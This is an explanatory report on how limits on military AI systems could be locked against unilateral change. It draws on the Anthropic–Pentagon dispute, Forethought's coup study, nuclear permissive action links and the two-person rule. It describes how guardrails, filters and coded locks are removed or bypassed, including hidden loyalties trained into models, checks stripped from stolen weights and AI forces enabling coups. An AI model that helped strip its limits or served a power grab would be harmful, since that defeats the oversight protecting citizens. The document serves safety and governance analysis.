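# Locking the limits on military AI so that no one party can change them

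## What is being locked, and against whom

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. United States Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for all three during the 2026 strikes on Iran, according to press accounts collected in Abiri's *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). Such systems often have limits, or constraints, which are rules about what the system will not do or what people must not use it for. These limits may be built into the system or imposed from outside. A change is unilateral when one party removes or loosens a limit without any other party's consent. The question is whether anyone can build a military AI system that prevents such changes.

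In a hypothetical example, a state buys a strike-planning system. A commander describes an objective, an AI model proposes targets, routes and weapons, and officers approve the plan. A small limits file, separate from the model, holds the coordinates of the national border and one rule, which forbids strikes inside the border. Software checks every plan against the file and rejects any that breaks the rule.

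Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, suggests a similar rule, a "hard line" against AI weapons firing on domestic citizens. Fully autonomous weapons would operate only abroad, or at home against foreign invaders and hostile AI systems, and only the human army would respond to an insurrection by humans. The study labels the idea speculative and warns of dangerous edge cases. Invasion is an obvious edge case for the cruder rule in the limits file, since a state with enemy troops on its soil has good reason to strike its own territory. Somebody therefore has to be able to change the file, and the important question is who can do so and with whose agreement.

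### Five places where a limit can sit

**In the weights.** A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly, many times over. The weights determine how the model behaves, and whoever holds them can copy, run and alter the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on far fewer examples, to change its weights and therefore its behaviour. A trained refusal is a tendency, learned through training, to decline certain requests. In the example, the model itself would decline to draft a strike on a domestic city, whatever the limits file contained.

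The developer sets this kind of limit. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model, and the document's crucial role in training. The developer can also set different limits for different customers. Anthropic told *TIME*, as Abiri recounts, that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". Changing the limits takes a training run and whatever testing the developer thinks prudent. A customer who has the weights can attempt the fine-tuning itself, but one without them has to ask the developer. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would probably need Anthropic's engineers to adapt the model for military use.

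A limit can be placed in a **runtime filter**, separate software that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. Whoever runs the computers on which the filter operates controls it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, describes an arrangement in which the company keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, serves the model only from the cloud, and itself runs and updates the classifiers, programs that sort requests into permitted and forbidden. The company, but not the department, can therefore tighten or loosen the filter by itself, as fast as it can release software. If the same model ran on a computer aboard a drone, the armed force would control the filter instead. OpenAI declines to deploy on such devices, citing possible use in autonomous lethal weapons.

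Outsiders have few ways to check which filters are in place. A senior official told Axios in February 2026, according to The Decoder, that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift ordinary users' guardrails for Pentagon work. About two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it was not supplying "guardrails off" models under its new classified agreement. Both statements may be true, since a vendor can remove one set of filters and install another.

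**In a settings file.** The limit is plain data, such as a list of coordinates or forbidden target types. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses geofencing, which confines a weapon to a mapped area, as a finer constraint than a limit on range. Weapons limited in this way could not deliver their payload outside the permitted conditions "as long as the constraints hold". But without further protection, a settings file is the easiest of the five to alter. A technician with permission to write to it can redraw a border in minutes, without retraining a model or negotiating with anyone.

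A contractual limit restricts what people may do with a model but doesn't change the model itself. When the Pentagon demanded Claude for "all lawful purposes" in February 2026, Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans. Abiri describes these constraints as "contractual, not constitutional" because they came from the terms of sale, not from the published document that shapes Claude's character.

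Amending a contract takes both parties, so neither can rewrite the limits alone, but they can agree to changes quickly. OpenAI and the department reached their agreement on February 27, 2026 and had added new wording on domestic surveillance by March 2. Either side can also break the terms or walk away. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is termination, which comes after the forbidden use has happened. A government that dislikes a vendor's terms can also look for another vendor. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February, with a six-month transition, and Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon* (2026) described a Pentagon memo allowing exemptions beyond that period where no alternative existed. The government could therefore escape a contractual limit, but doing so would take months. Courts have since ruled both ways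 on the Pentagon's measures against the company, as Deutscher reported in *Court rules Pentagon can't ban Anthropic's AI models* (2026) and Reuters reported in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

**The limits can be written into law.** Forethought says laws are harder to establish and remove than company policies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complains that Congress can take several years to act. That slowness helps keep the limits in place, because where the legislature is independent, no president or minister can repeal a statute alone.

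Many of the rules on military AI, however, are departmental directives, which the department that issues them can rewrite. OpenAI's contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The company says the contract refers to those laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published wording, the clause on human control has no date, while the next sentence, on testing, cites a directive of January 25, 2023. A lawyer for the department could argue from this difference that the undated clause refers to whatever policy is in force at the time. A statute, too, cannot by itself prevent the strike-planning system from producing a forbidden plan, because it depends on people obeying it or being made to obey it.

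A state could put the rule against strikes on its own territory in all five places. Someone who edited the limits file would still have to get past the model's refusal and the filter. But the extra layers help only to the extent that different parties control them. A ministry that holds the weights, runs the filter and keeps the file can change all three by itself.

### The parties who might act alone

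| Party | What it controls | How it might loosen the rule against strikes at home |
|---|---|---|
| Head of government | The ministry and the chain of command | Orders a new limits file, or a system without one |
| Defence ministry | The machines, the contracts, often the keys | Issues a new file, rewrites its directive, retrains the model if it has the weights |
| Commander | A unit and its equipment | Tells a technician to disable the check |
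| Operator | The console | Edits the file, if access rights allow |
| Vendor | The model, the filter, the updates | Sends out an update with weaker rules |
| Thief | A captured device or a stolen copy of the weights | Strips the checks from the copy |
| Foreign supplier | Chips, software or updates made under another state's law | Alters the limits from abroad, perhaps on its government's orders |

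Military planners are familiar with the threats in the bottom two rows. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for keeping autonomous systems within the law, lists among its risks a captured device turned against its owner and an allied system that violates another state's export conditions. Forethought worries more about insiders. It rates senior executives at AI companies as the greatest threat, because they may have or demand the permissions needed to access a model without guardrails or to train a hidden loyalty into a model.

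Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, concentrate on the vendor. A supplier can write its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service, change the model's behaviour through an update, or suspend access. It can also keep the customer from knowing why the system refused a request, and over time officers may adjust their expectations to what the product will do. None of this requires ill will. Wei and Shu propose that the state own the refusal logic, the choice of version and the final approval, and use commercial models as replaceable parts. Their argument is conceptual and untested by experiment, as they acknowledge, but the dependence they describe is real enough. Their design takes control of the limits away from the vendor but does little to stop the state from changing them on its own.

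### Why bind the legitimate owner?

Many officials think the defense ministry should control these limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as Albergotti reported in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (2026). In the military's view, the armed forces should decide how to use a model in war, as they do with any other weapon the Pentagon buys, because an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters and courts.

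The argument for binding the owner starts from the check that human subordinates place on power. Forethought observes that even dictators have needed soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions, but all of them needed soldiers willing to take part. An AI force could remove that need. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a state under threat hurriedly buys robots to replace soldiers and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes obey the leader, so the purchase could enable a coup even if nobody was planning one at the time.

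*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) compares AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) directly with soldiers. It uses a hypothetical from a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders a Navy special-operations team to assassinate a political rival. The team would have a legal duty to refuse and could be punished for obeying, but an AI agent has no career or liberty to lose. The paper calls agents trained for loyalty alone "AI henchmen" and argues that governments should use law-following AI instead. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) sets out this proposal at length. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues) defines law-following AI as AI that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

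This worry grows as fewer people remain in the chain of command, even if some are never removed. In the strike-planning example, officers still approve each plan, and any of them can refuse a target in their own capital. Forethought's scenarios assume AI much more capable than what existed when the study appeared in April 2025. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei warns that there may be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

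There are serious objections to having a machine judge whether orders are legal. It will sometimes be wrong, and in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about what the law is. Forethought concedes both points and adds that people may be reluctant to trust AI with such judgments at all. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, though they think there are good arguments that it would not. The rule in the limits file avoids some of this difficulty because a coordinate is either inside the border or outside it, but the rule also creates the problem of the invading army.

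The principle that a company should not overrule an elected government is a good argument against vendor control, but it does not settle whether the government should be able to change every limit on its own. Abiri thinks Anthropic has resisted more forcefully than any other major AI company, but also that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on one chief executive's fortitude. Abiri would give the decision to legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. A legislature can bind a ministry without giving a vendor any control.

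### Keeping outsiders out, and binding the owner

Stopping people without authority from changing a limit is a different problem from stopping the authority that owns the machine and holds its keys, though the two are easily confused.

A digital signature can protect the limits from outsiders, but not from the people authorised to sign them. It is a code attached to a file, made with a secret number called the signing key, and it proves who approved the file and that nobody has altered it since. A device can check the signature with a matching public key, which need not be secret and cannot be used to make signatures. Suppose the planning system accepts a limits file only with a valid signature from the ministry. A thief who captures the system and moves the border by a kilometre cannot produce a signature for the altered file, so the system rejects it. A minister who wants the same change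 has the file edited and signed in the ordinary way, and the system installs it because the signature is valid.

Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, likewise keep out people who lack authorization. Engineers understand this first problem fairly well, because the defender has something the attacker lacks, whether a code, a key or physical possession. An owner has all of these. It can sign a new file, replace the software that checks signatures, order its engineers to retrain the model, or take the machine apart at leisure. If all that fails, it can buy another system.

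Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some would survive. Its example is that a government cannot rewrite the terms on which a company sells to it on its own. The Anthropic dispute only partly supports this argument, because the administration could not rewrite the terms but began replacing the company instead.

A lock binds the owner only if changing the limits requires something held by a party the owner cannot command. In the example, a court or a legislative committee might hold a second signing key, so that the ministry could no longer move the border with its signature alone. This would still fail if the ministry could load the same model onto a machine that does not require the second signature.

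## Permissive action links: the coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American laboratories developed it around 1960 because the United States had put nuclear weapons within reach of people it did not fully trust, many of them allies. The United States therefore had to keep control of weapons that others physically held.

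### American bombs on allied runways

*US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005) describes how crews carrying early American bombs kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it on the way to the target. From 1957, new weapons left the factory sealed and complete, so anyone who took one had all its parts. Meanwhile, the United States was deploying nuclear weapons across Western Europe, where NATO relied on them to stop a Soviet armoured invasion. Allied air forces flew some of the aircraft that carried them, although American law required the United States to keep possession of the weapons.

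In late 1960 members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, inspected the European bases with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. On one runway they found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to fly, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The visitors asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off. He said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

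At a secret session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, told General Lyman Lemnitzer, then head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the Americans in Europe had "just a token custody" of the nuclear weapons there. Holifield feared sabotage, espionage or what he called a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with a shaky government. He worried most about France, where gunmen had just fired on President de Gaulle's car. Bellovin (2004), a computer-security researcher who has studied the public record on PALs, recalls in *The secret code is 00000000* that France had earlier set off one of its own nuclear devices to keep it from rebel generals in Algeria.

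Agnew proposed an electronic lock whose master control the United States would keep, and described the design in a January 1961 memo. By February officials were discussing such a device as a way of "raising the threshold of command", according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern*. In the same conversation Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, brought up a four-hour communication delay, a problem the project faced for years.

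Kennedy gave the order on June 6, 1962, in National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). In an attached paper, Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a lone psychotic, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, prevent unauthorized use by American or allied troops in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. He thought existing measures at least partly dealt with the lone psychotic. Protection against seizure would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock, and engineers still had to develop one.

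Wiesner priced five programmes for installing PALs. The smallest, at about $3 million, would have covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft by June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which cost about $23 million and covered every weapon assigned to NATO, including those of American forces. It was due to be completed in August 1964. Some weapons already had PALs by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but the Jupiters in Turkey did not. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to fire them without the president's explicit permission.

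### Why the generals objected, and what changed their minds

Agnew told the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project in 2005 that the armed forces were "tremendously opposed" to the lock. They took it as a sign of distrust and asked what would happen if the code never came. Agnew replied that they were not supposed to go without it.

Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee that communications in a nuclear war would be tenuous, and that he did not want American forces to be unable to use their weapons because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Holifield sympathised. His committee had visited a base that depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the NATO commander in Paris.

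Wiesner conceded that a weapon would not work if the code did not arrive, but called this a problem of communication and management. He said commanders could hold the code at any level they liked and, if necessary, give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, making the weapon as ready to use as it was before the lock. His answer made PALs easier for the military to accept, but it also meant that the hardware alone guaranteed very little, since those who controlled the codes could relax the lock whenever they chose.

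Holifield and Lemnitzer both saw a use for the locks on weapons that allies could reach, but doubted the need for them on weapons under sole American control. Kennedy's order went further than the committee wanted, because it also covered the weapons of American forces in Europe.

The generals came to support the lock because it let them move weapons around freely. Agnew recalled an Air Force major general, John D. Stevenson, who liked it from the start because he could disperse his forces without worrying that somebody would use the weapons. Without it, he had to keep them locked up. Dispersed weapons are harder for an enemy to destroy in one attack, but those near the border are easier to capture, and a desperate junior officer might fire one. A coded lock reduced both dangers. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, likewise says the generals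 changed their minds because they could place weapons near the front without risking that the Soviets would capture and use them. Elliott finds it ironic that a device for controlling nuclear weapons encouraged the United States to deploy them more widely.

### A switch in the arming circuit

Agnew's memo describes a small decoder, electronic or electromechanical, in a part of the weapon that is hard to reach. A cable connects it to a socket near the surface, for instance on the warhead's cover. The decoder controls a switch in one of the circuits needed for arming, and the switch stays open until the right coded signal comes down the cable. In the prototype, the open switch prevented the capacitors that store the energy for firing the detonators from charging. Without that charge, the weapon cannot detonate as designed.

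An older bomb had dozens of detonators, and a lock on the wires leading to them would have needed a switch for each. A single switch in the arming circuit was enough, because the energy for all the detonators had to pass through that circuit first. Bellovin draws from this a general rule for controlling access, which is to find the one path that every use must take and block it. He adds that the lock should not contain the vital secret, so that someone who takes a device apart cannot learn from it how to arm another.

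To use a locked weapon, a crew needs the code from whoever holds it. The crew enters the code through a portable device or, on some aircraft, from the cockpit. The decoder then closes the switch, and the weapon is unlocked but not yet armed. Other devices may still block it, including sensors that must first detect the acceleration or fall of a real flight.

The new hardware was hard to fit to some of the bombs in Kennedy's programme. For these bombs, Wiesner proposed mechanical combination locks over the socket for the arming plug, without which the bomb could not be armed. He wanted the plugs kept in self-destructing safes. These measures were meant as a stopgap, but many of the mechanical locks stayed in service for about two decades.

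Later types had longer codes and accepted more commands:

| Type | Code | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | 3 digits, later 4 | Blocked a socket, a circuit or a compartment; two people could each know half of the longer code |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews opened with a plug-in device; unlimited tries |
| Category B | 4 digits | For bombs; crews could unlock it from the cockpit, check the code, relock the weapon or change the code; later models limited the number of tries |
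| Category C | 6 digits | Disabled the bomb after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | 6 digits | Accepted several codes, including ones for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Similar to Category D, with a longer code and at least partly electronic |

Published accounts differ on some details. Some give Category A a five-digit code, and most leave out Category C, which may only be a late version of B. The inner workings of the newer types are secret. A popular theory is that the code decrypts timing data that the weapon needs to fire properly, but Bellovin found no published evidence for it.

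Rekeying, or changing the code, lets the owner take back access. If a code leaks, or a commander learns it during a crisis that then passes, a technician can set a new one so that the old one stops working. With several codes per weapon, a headquarters can unlock one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked.

### Guessing the code, or going round it

A code of d digits has 10^d possible values. If the owner picks one at random, a thief who tries t different codes has a t/10^d chance of finding the right one. If a four-digit lock allows unlimited tries, a thief who takes ten seconds per try can test all 10,000 codes in about 28 hours, and on average will find the right one in half that time.

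Limiting the number of tries makes a code much harder to guess. The real limits are not public, but suppose the weapon allows ten tries. The thief's chance is then 1 in 1,000 with four digits, 1 in 100,000 with six, and 1 in 100 billion with twelve. Longer codes also help when an enemy captures many weapons. If an enemy has 100 weapons, each with its own four-digit code and ten tries, the chance of unlocking at least one is roughly 10 percent. With twelve digits, it is about one in a billion. These odds assume random codes. If the owner picks a code that is easy to remember, the thief will probably try it early.

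Designers worried more about someone bypassing the lock than about someone guessing the code. Early PALs were attached to the weapon's electrical circuits, and a competent technician might have wired around them. Engineers responded by placing the lock deep inside the weapon. They also put misleading markings on some early switches, so that anyone without the manual would have trouble telling what the parts did.

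In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory looked for a way to make the weapon useless once somebody interfered with the lock, instead of trying to build an indestructible lock. By 1964 they had shown that this approach could work. It is called tamper response, a design that disables a device or erases its secrets when someone tries to open or bypass it. Later weapons had a protective skin around the lock or the whole weapon, and piercing it did irreparable damage. Entering too many wrong codes could also disable the weapon, which then had to go back to the factory for reassembly.

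Tamper response gives an attacker only one chance to get everything right, but it also gives an enemy a new way to disarm the owner. Anyone who can set off the response from outside can ruin a working bomb without opening it. Designers therefore had to make the skin sensitive to a thief's tools but not to rough handling or nearby explosions.

Experts disagree about how well PALs work. Bellovin concludes that bypassing the early PALs was possible though difficult, and that bypassing Category F does not appear to be possible. Agnew was less confident, saying in his 2005 interview that people with real access to a weapon and enough time could bypass the lock however clever the design, though a thief could not simply "grab it and run with it". The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) is closer to Agnew's view. It defines use control as the measures that allow authorized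 use and "prevent or delay unauthorized use", and says PALs "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. Delay may be enough if a bomb is stolen, since soldiers will be searching for it, but it is much less useful against a state that has the weapon in its own laboratory and no reason to hurry.

### Accidents and adversaries

Nuclear weapons also contain safety devices, which look like locks but serve to prevent accidents, whereas security devices stop people who intend to misuse the weapon. The main safety devices are strong links and weak links. A strong link is a rugged mechanical switch that keeps electrical energy away from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of signals. A weak link is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early under stress, such as a capacitor that a fire will ruin before the strong link fails.

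Weapons usually have two strong links of different construction. One responds to a deliberate human input, and the other to sensors that detect a proper flight. Engineers aimed for a chance of less than one in a thousand that an accident would defeat each link. If both links meet that target and fail independently, the chance that an accident defeats both is less than one in a million.

The pattern that opens a strong link consists of 24 binary signals, which allows about 16.8 million combinations, far more than a six-digit PAL code. The pattern has to be one that a fire, a crash or a short circuit would almost never produce, and keeping it secret doesn't help with that. Bellovin points out that it is not classified, so an enemy who has read the manual can produce it on purpose.

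Software has the same two kinds of check. In the strike-planning example, a program might reject a limits file with a missing coordinate or a border that crosses itself. That check would catch those errors, but it would accept a well-formed file in which a technician had deliberately entered the wrong border. A developer who tests a limit only against mistakes and random faults learns little about how well it would withstand someone trying to remove it.

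### The code that unlocks and the message that authorizes

The code that unlocks a weapon is different from the message that orders its use. The president carries a card with authorization codes, which prove to people down the chain of command that an order is genuine. The PAL codes are kept elsewhere, and Bellovin reports that air bases hold them in encrypted form. He also recounts that President Carter's card once went to the cleaners and that the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Nobody could have used either card to unlock a weapon, because neither contained a PAL code.

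Elliott adds that those who control the PAL codes must verify the authentication codes before they accept a launch order. But the weapon checks only the code it receives, so an officer who obtained a PAL code improperly could unlock the weapon. Restricting the release of PAL codes to valid orders therefore depends on people and procedures, including the rules that divide codes between two people.

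Somebody also has to decide how widely to share the unlocking codes. If a single headquarters holds them all, one bomb or broken radio link can make the whole arsenal useless. If more people lower in the chain of command hold them, the risk of theft or misuse grows. Suppose that n posts each hold a full set, that war destroys any given post with probability q, and that any given post leaks its codes with probability p. If these events are independent, the chance that no codes survive is q^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With made-up values of 30 percent for q and 1 percent for p, a single post gives a 30 percent chance of losing the codes and a 1 percent chance of a leak. Five posts reduce the chance of losing them all to about 0.2 percent but raise the chance of a leak to nearly 5 percent.

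There is no neutral way to set n, because the choice depends on which failure the owner fears more. The military emphasised the survival of the force, and the codes spread fairly widely, though not to the commanders of individual weapons. A writer in War on the Rocks argues that no command system can reconcile the flexibility that war requires with the tight control that prevents unauthorized launches. More reliable communications ease this conflict by reducing the need to store codes near the weapons.

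### Late locks, missing locks and eight zeros

Kennedy's programme was supposed to finish in 1964, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows how urgent the White House considered it. Yet in 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Installing the PALs took another two years. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had only mechanical locks.

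The Navy largely did without PALs. Foreign troops had little chance of seizing a submarine, and radio contact with a submerged submarine was slow and unreliable, so a captain might never have received a code. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required most of the crew to take part. Elliott wrote in 2005 that a crew could in theory conspire to launch because no outside code was strictly necessary. This may already have been out of date, since Bellovin reports that the Navy had added a use-control system to its submarine missiles by 1997.

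The most famous failure concerns the Minuteman, the land-based missile that made up much of the American deterrent. Jacobson (2018), in *Q&A*, notes that Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974. Blair (2004), in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed in the 1960s about the locks on these missiles. By Blair's account, which Elliott summarises, McNamara had made sure the missiles got locks, but Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran them, set every code to 00000000 so that the locks would not slow a launch. The locks were not really used until 1977.

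The Air Force later told Congress that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) stood by his claim, writing that before 1977 crews had to set a panel in the launch control center to eight zeros before they turned their keys, and that the missiles would not accept a launch command otherwise. The Air Force's sentence can be read narrowly, because no crew has ever fired a Minuteman in war, but most readers would take it as a flat denial. Blair's account deserves more weight than this one-sentence rebuttal because he had worked in these launch centers and described the panel in detail.

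Bellovin did not dispute the zeros but said Blair was wrong to call the lock a PAL. A PAL is inside the weapon, behind the tamper-resistant barrier. The panel was part of a use-control system for the missile's launch, so a thief who removed the warhead would leave that lock behind. The public documents support this distinction. In the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off any decision on PALs for the missile until they had a feasibility report. The department's 1996 manual lists the launch code for land-based missiles separately from PALs.

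Bellovin also argued that PALs were meant to deal with physical capture and had "nothing to do with our own launch officers". This is right about the main motive but too strong, because Wiesner's 1962 paper listed misuse by American forces among the things a lock might prevent. Bellovin was not particularly surprised by the zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared being unable to fire.

According to Blair, the command that operated the missiles made the lock useless, whatever its proper name, by choosing a code that every crew knew. In a review of Eric Schlosser's investigation of nuclear accidents, Blair (2014) argues that this was part of a pattern in which the wish for usable weapons overrode safety, and defense secretaries and presidents often did not know the dangers. If McNamara thought the locks were working, he could have learned otherwise only by checking how the command had set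 them.

### What carries over to software

Designers of a military AI system can apply several of these principles directly. They can put the check at a step that every strike plan must pass through, keep the secret that authorizes changes out of the machine, and limit the number of attempts to enter it. They can also separate the order to change a limit from the key that makes the change possible. Someone outside the operating unit has to inspect the settings, because the unit may otherwise choose ones that protect no better than a code of eight zeros.

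Much of the rest of this protection is weaker for an AI model because its weights can be copied. A thief who sets off a captured bomb's tamper response loses the bomb, but a thief with a file of model weights can make a fresh copy before each guess, so limiting the number of tries doesn't help. If a twelve-digit code were the file's only protection, a computer testing a billion codes a second would try every possibility in under 17 minutes. A longer key solves this problem. The same computer would need about 10^22 years to try every 128-bit key, a common length in modern encryption. But the model has to be decrypted before it can run, and anyone who copies it in that state does not need the key.

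A bomb also has a physical path that its energy must follow, while a software check is a few instructions that whoever controls the computer can delete. Engineers can try to recover some of the bomb's advantages by tying an AI model to a chip that erases its keys when someone opens the chip, but erasing one machine's keys does not disable a usable copy elsewhere.

PALs also leave the choice of target to whoever issues the codes. Agnew worried about unauthorized use by people with physical access, and his only comment on authorized use was "OK". An officer with a valid code can unlock the weapon for any target, including one in the owner's own country. The rule in the limits file, by contrast, is meant to hold even when the order comes from the highest authority.

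Other nuclear states understood that such a lock benefits whoever controls it. The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, but the Soviets declined and relied on having people watch one another. When American officials considered helping Pakistan with PALs, Pakistani officials feared that the devices would contain a hidden kill switch that Washington could use.

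## The two-person rule and its limit at the top of the chain of command

The United States tries never to leave one person alone with a nuclear weapon or its codes, because that person could misuse them. Its two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present and take part in a sensitive act. The rule applies to mechanics, couriers and launch crews, but not to the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent.

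### What the rule requires

The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) cover the Minuteman III, the current American land-based missile. They repeat the Defense Department's general rule that at least two authorized people must be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. The rule also requires them to know the safety and security requirements and be able to detect "incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task being performed", so even a trustworthy guard doesn't count as the second person if he or she can't tell a correct step from a wrong one.

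The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) also requires any team member who sees a wrong act to move at once to stop it and to report it. Members must be trained, certified by a programme that screens people for reliability, and assigned to the particular task. Two people with only interim certificates can't form a team.

A violation of the two-person rule occurs when a lone person had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or one of its critical parts, even if that person touched nothing. A technician may still go alone into a lavatory that gives no access to the weapon.

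The U.S. Air Force also keeps some well-qualified people off these teams. It runs a programme that studies how someone might launch a missile without authority. Its *AFI 91-106* (2019) limits the later assignments of people who have had access to that programme, so that those who have learned how to defeat the controls do not then work beside a weapon.

The Air Force "may not unilaterally change the safety rules" or issue looser ones of its own. The Department of Defense has more freedom to loosen them. Its *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) requires a formal approval process for the rules. In an emergency, a commander may depart from many of them, including the two-person rule, but even then no one may use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order.

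### Maintenance, launch and divided codes

When two technicians work on a warhead, one may carry out the steps while the other watches. They must follow the critical steps exactly as written. Numbered or specially marked seals on certain switches and covers show whether anyone has opened them since the last check. If the technicians find a broken seal, their unit must keep control of the system until someone has investigated.

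Some launch tests use real missiles in their silos, with the parts needed for flight disconnected. Before such a test, a separate two-person team must check the maintenance team's work, including that the first-stage ignition cable is disconnected and the guidance battery has been removed. The checkers are more likely to notice a missed step than the people who think they have just done it.

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five underground launch centers, each with two officers on duty. According to *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020), when a launch order arrives, the crew unlocks a safe and compares the codes inside with the one in the message. If they match, the officers enter the targets and launch. The whole process takes two to seven minutes. Air Force rules require both officers to authenticate the order before they begin. President and the Bomb's *Two-man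 rule* explains that the launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

The two officers together cast only one vote. If a second launch center votes the same way, the missiles launch. If it doesn't, a timer of at least 30 minutes gives the other centers time to notice the lone vote and cancel it with an inhibit command. Any crew that sees signs of an unauthorized launch must start the inhibit procedure immediately. If nobody cancels the vote, it takes effect when the timer runs out, so a center that is the only one to survive in a war can still launch.

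At least two launch control centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch. When only one center can, the Air Force usually removes that center's launch codes, so its crew can only cancel a launch. The codes may be restored at higher states of alert, but the rules then require two full crews in that center, and both must authenticate the order. Four officers must still agree, but all four are in the same room.

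The Air Force also divides secrets, a practice called split knowledge. No individual, courier team or installation team may hold a combination of codes that reveals everything needed to enable or launch a weapon, so two couriers who conspired would still lack part of what they needed. During some maintenance at a launch center, a single guard watches an entrance with two combination locks. The guard knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also seals the door with a numbered wire and checks the number with someone at another site.

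The security of a code shared between two people depends on how it is divided. On the old mechanical locks, each person could know half of a four-digit code. If the code is 4831 and one person knows "48", only 100 of the 10,000 possibilities remain, and that person could try them all. A better method gives the first person a random number, say 7265, and the second person 7676, chosen so that adding the two digit by digit and dropping any tens gives 4831. Knowing only one of these numbers doesn't help, because all 10,000 codes remain equally likely.

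### How two people fail together

Suppose 1 officer in 1,000 would attempt a forbidden act. If two officers are independent, the chance that both would attempt it is one in a million. But suppose 1 in 20 such officers could get a partner to help through persuasion, orders or deception. Either officer might be the one who starts it, so the chance that both take part rises to about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times greater. These numbers are invented, but they show why so many of the Air Force's rules are meant to keep the second person independent of the first.

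The Air Force describes the rule as a safeguard against a "lone individual", but two people who conspire can defeat it. Physical barriers also vary in quality. Ron Rosenbaum wrote in *Harper's* in 1978 that missile officers had told him how one person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string. The second launch center is better protection because its officers are miles away and can see the vote.

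Rank is a harder problem because a lieutenant may hesitate to stop a colonel. One of the two officers in a launch center may usually sleep, but both must be awake if anyone else comes in. The rules make an exception for a few senior commanders, provided the commander comes alone, has never seen the unauthorized-launch studies and doesn't know the current unlock codes. These conditions limit the exception to commanders who know too little to exploit the visit.

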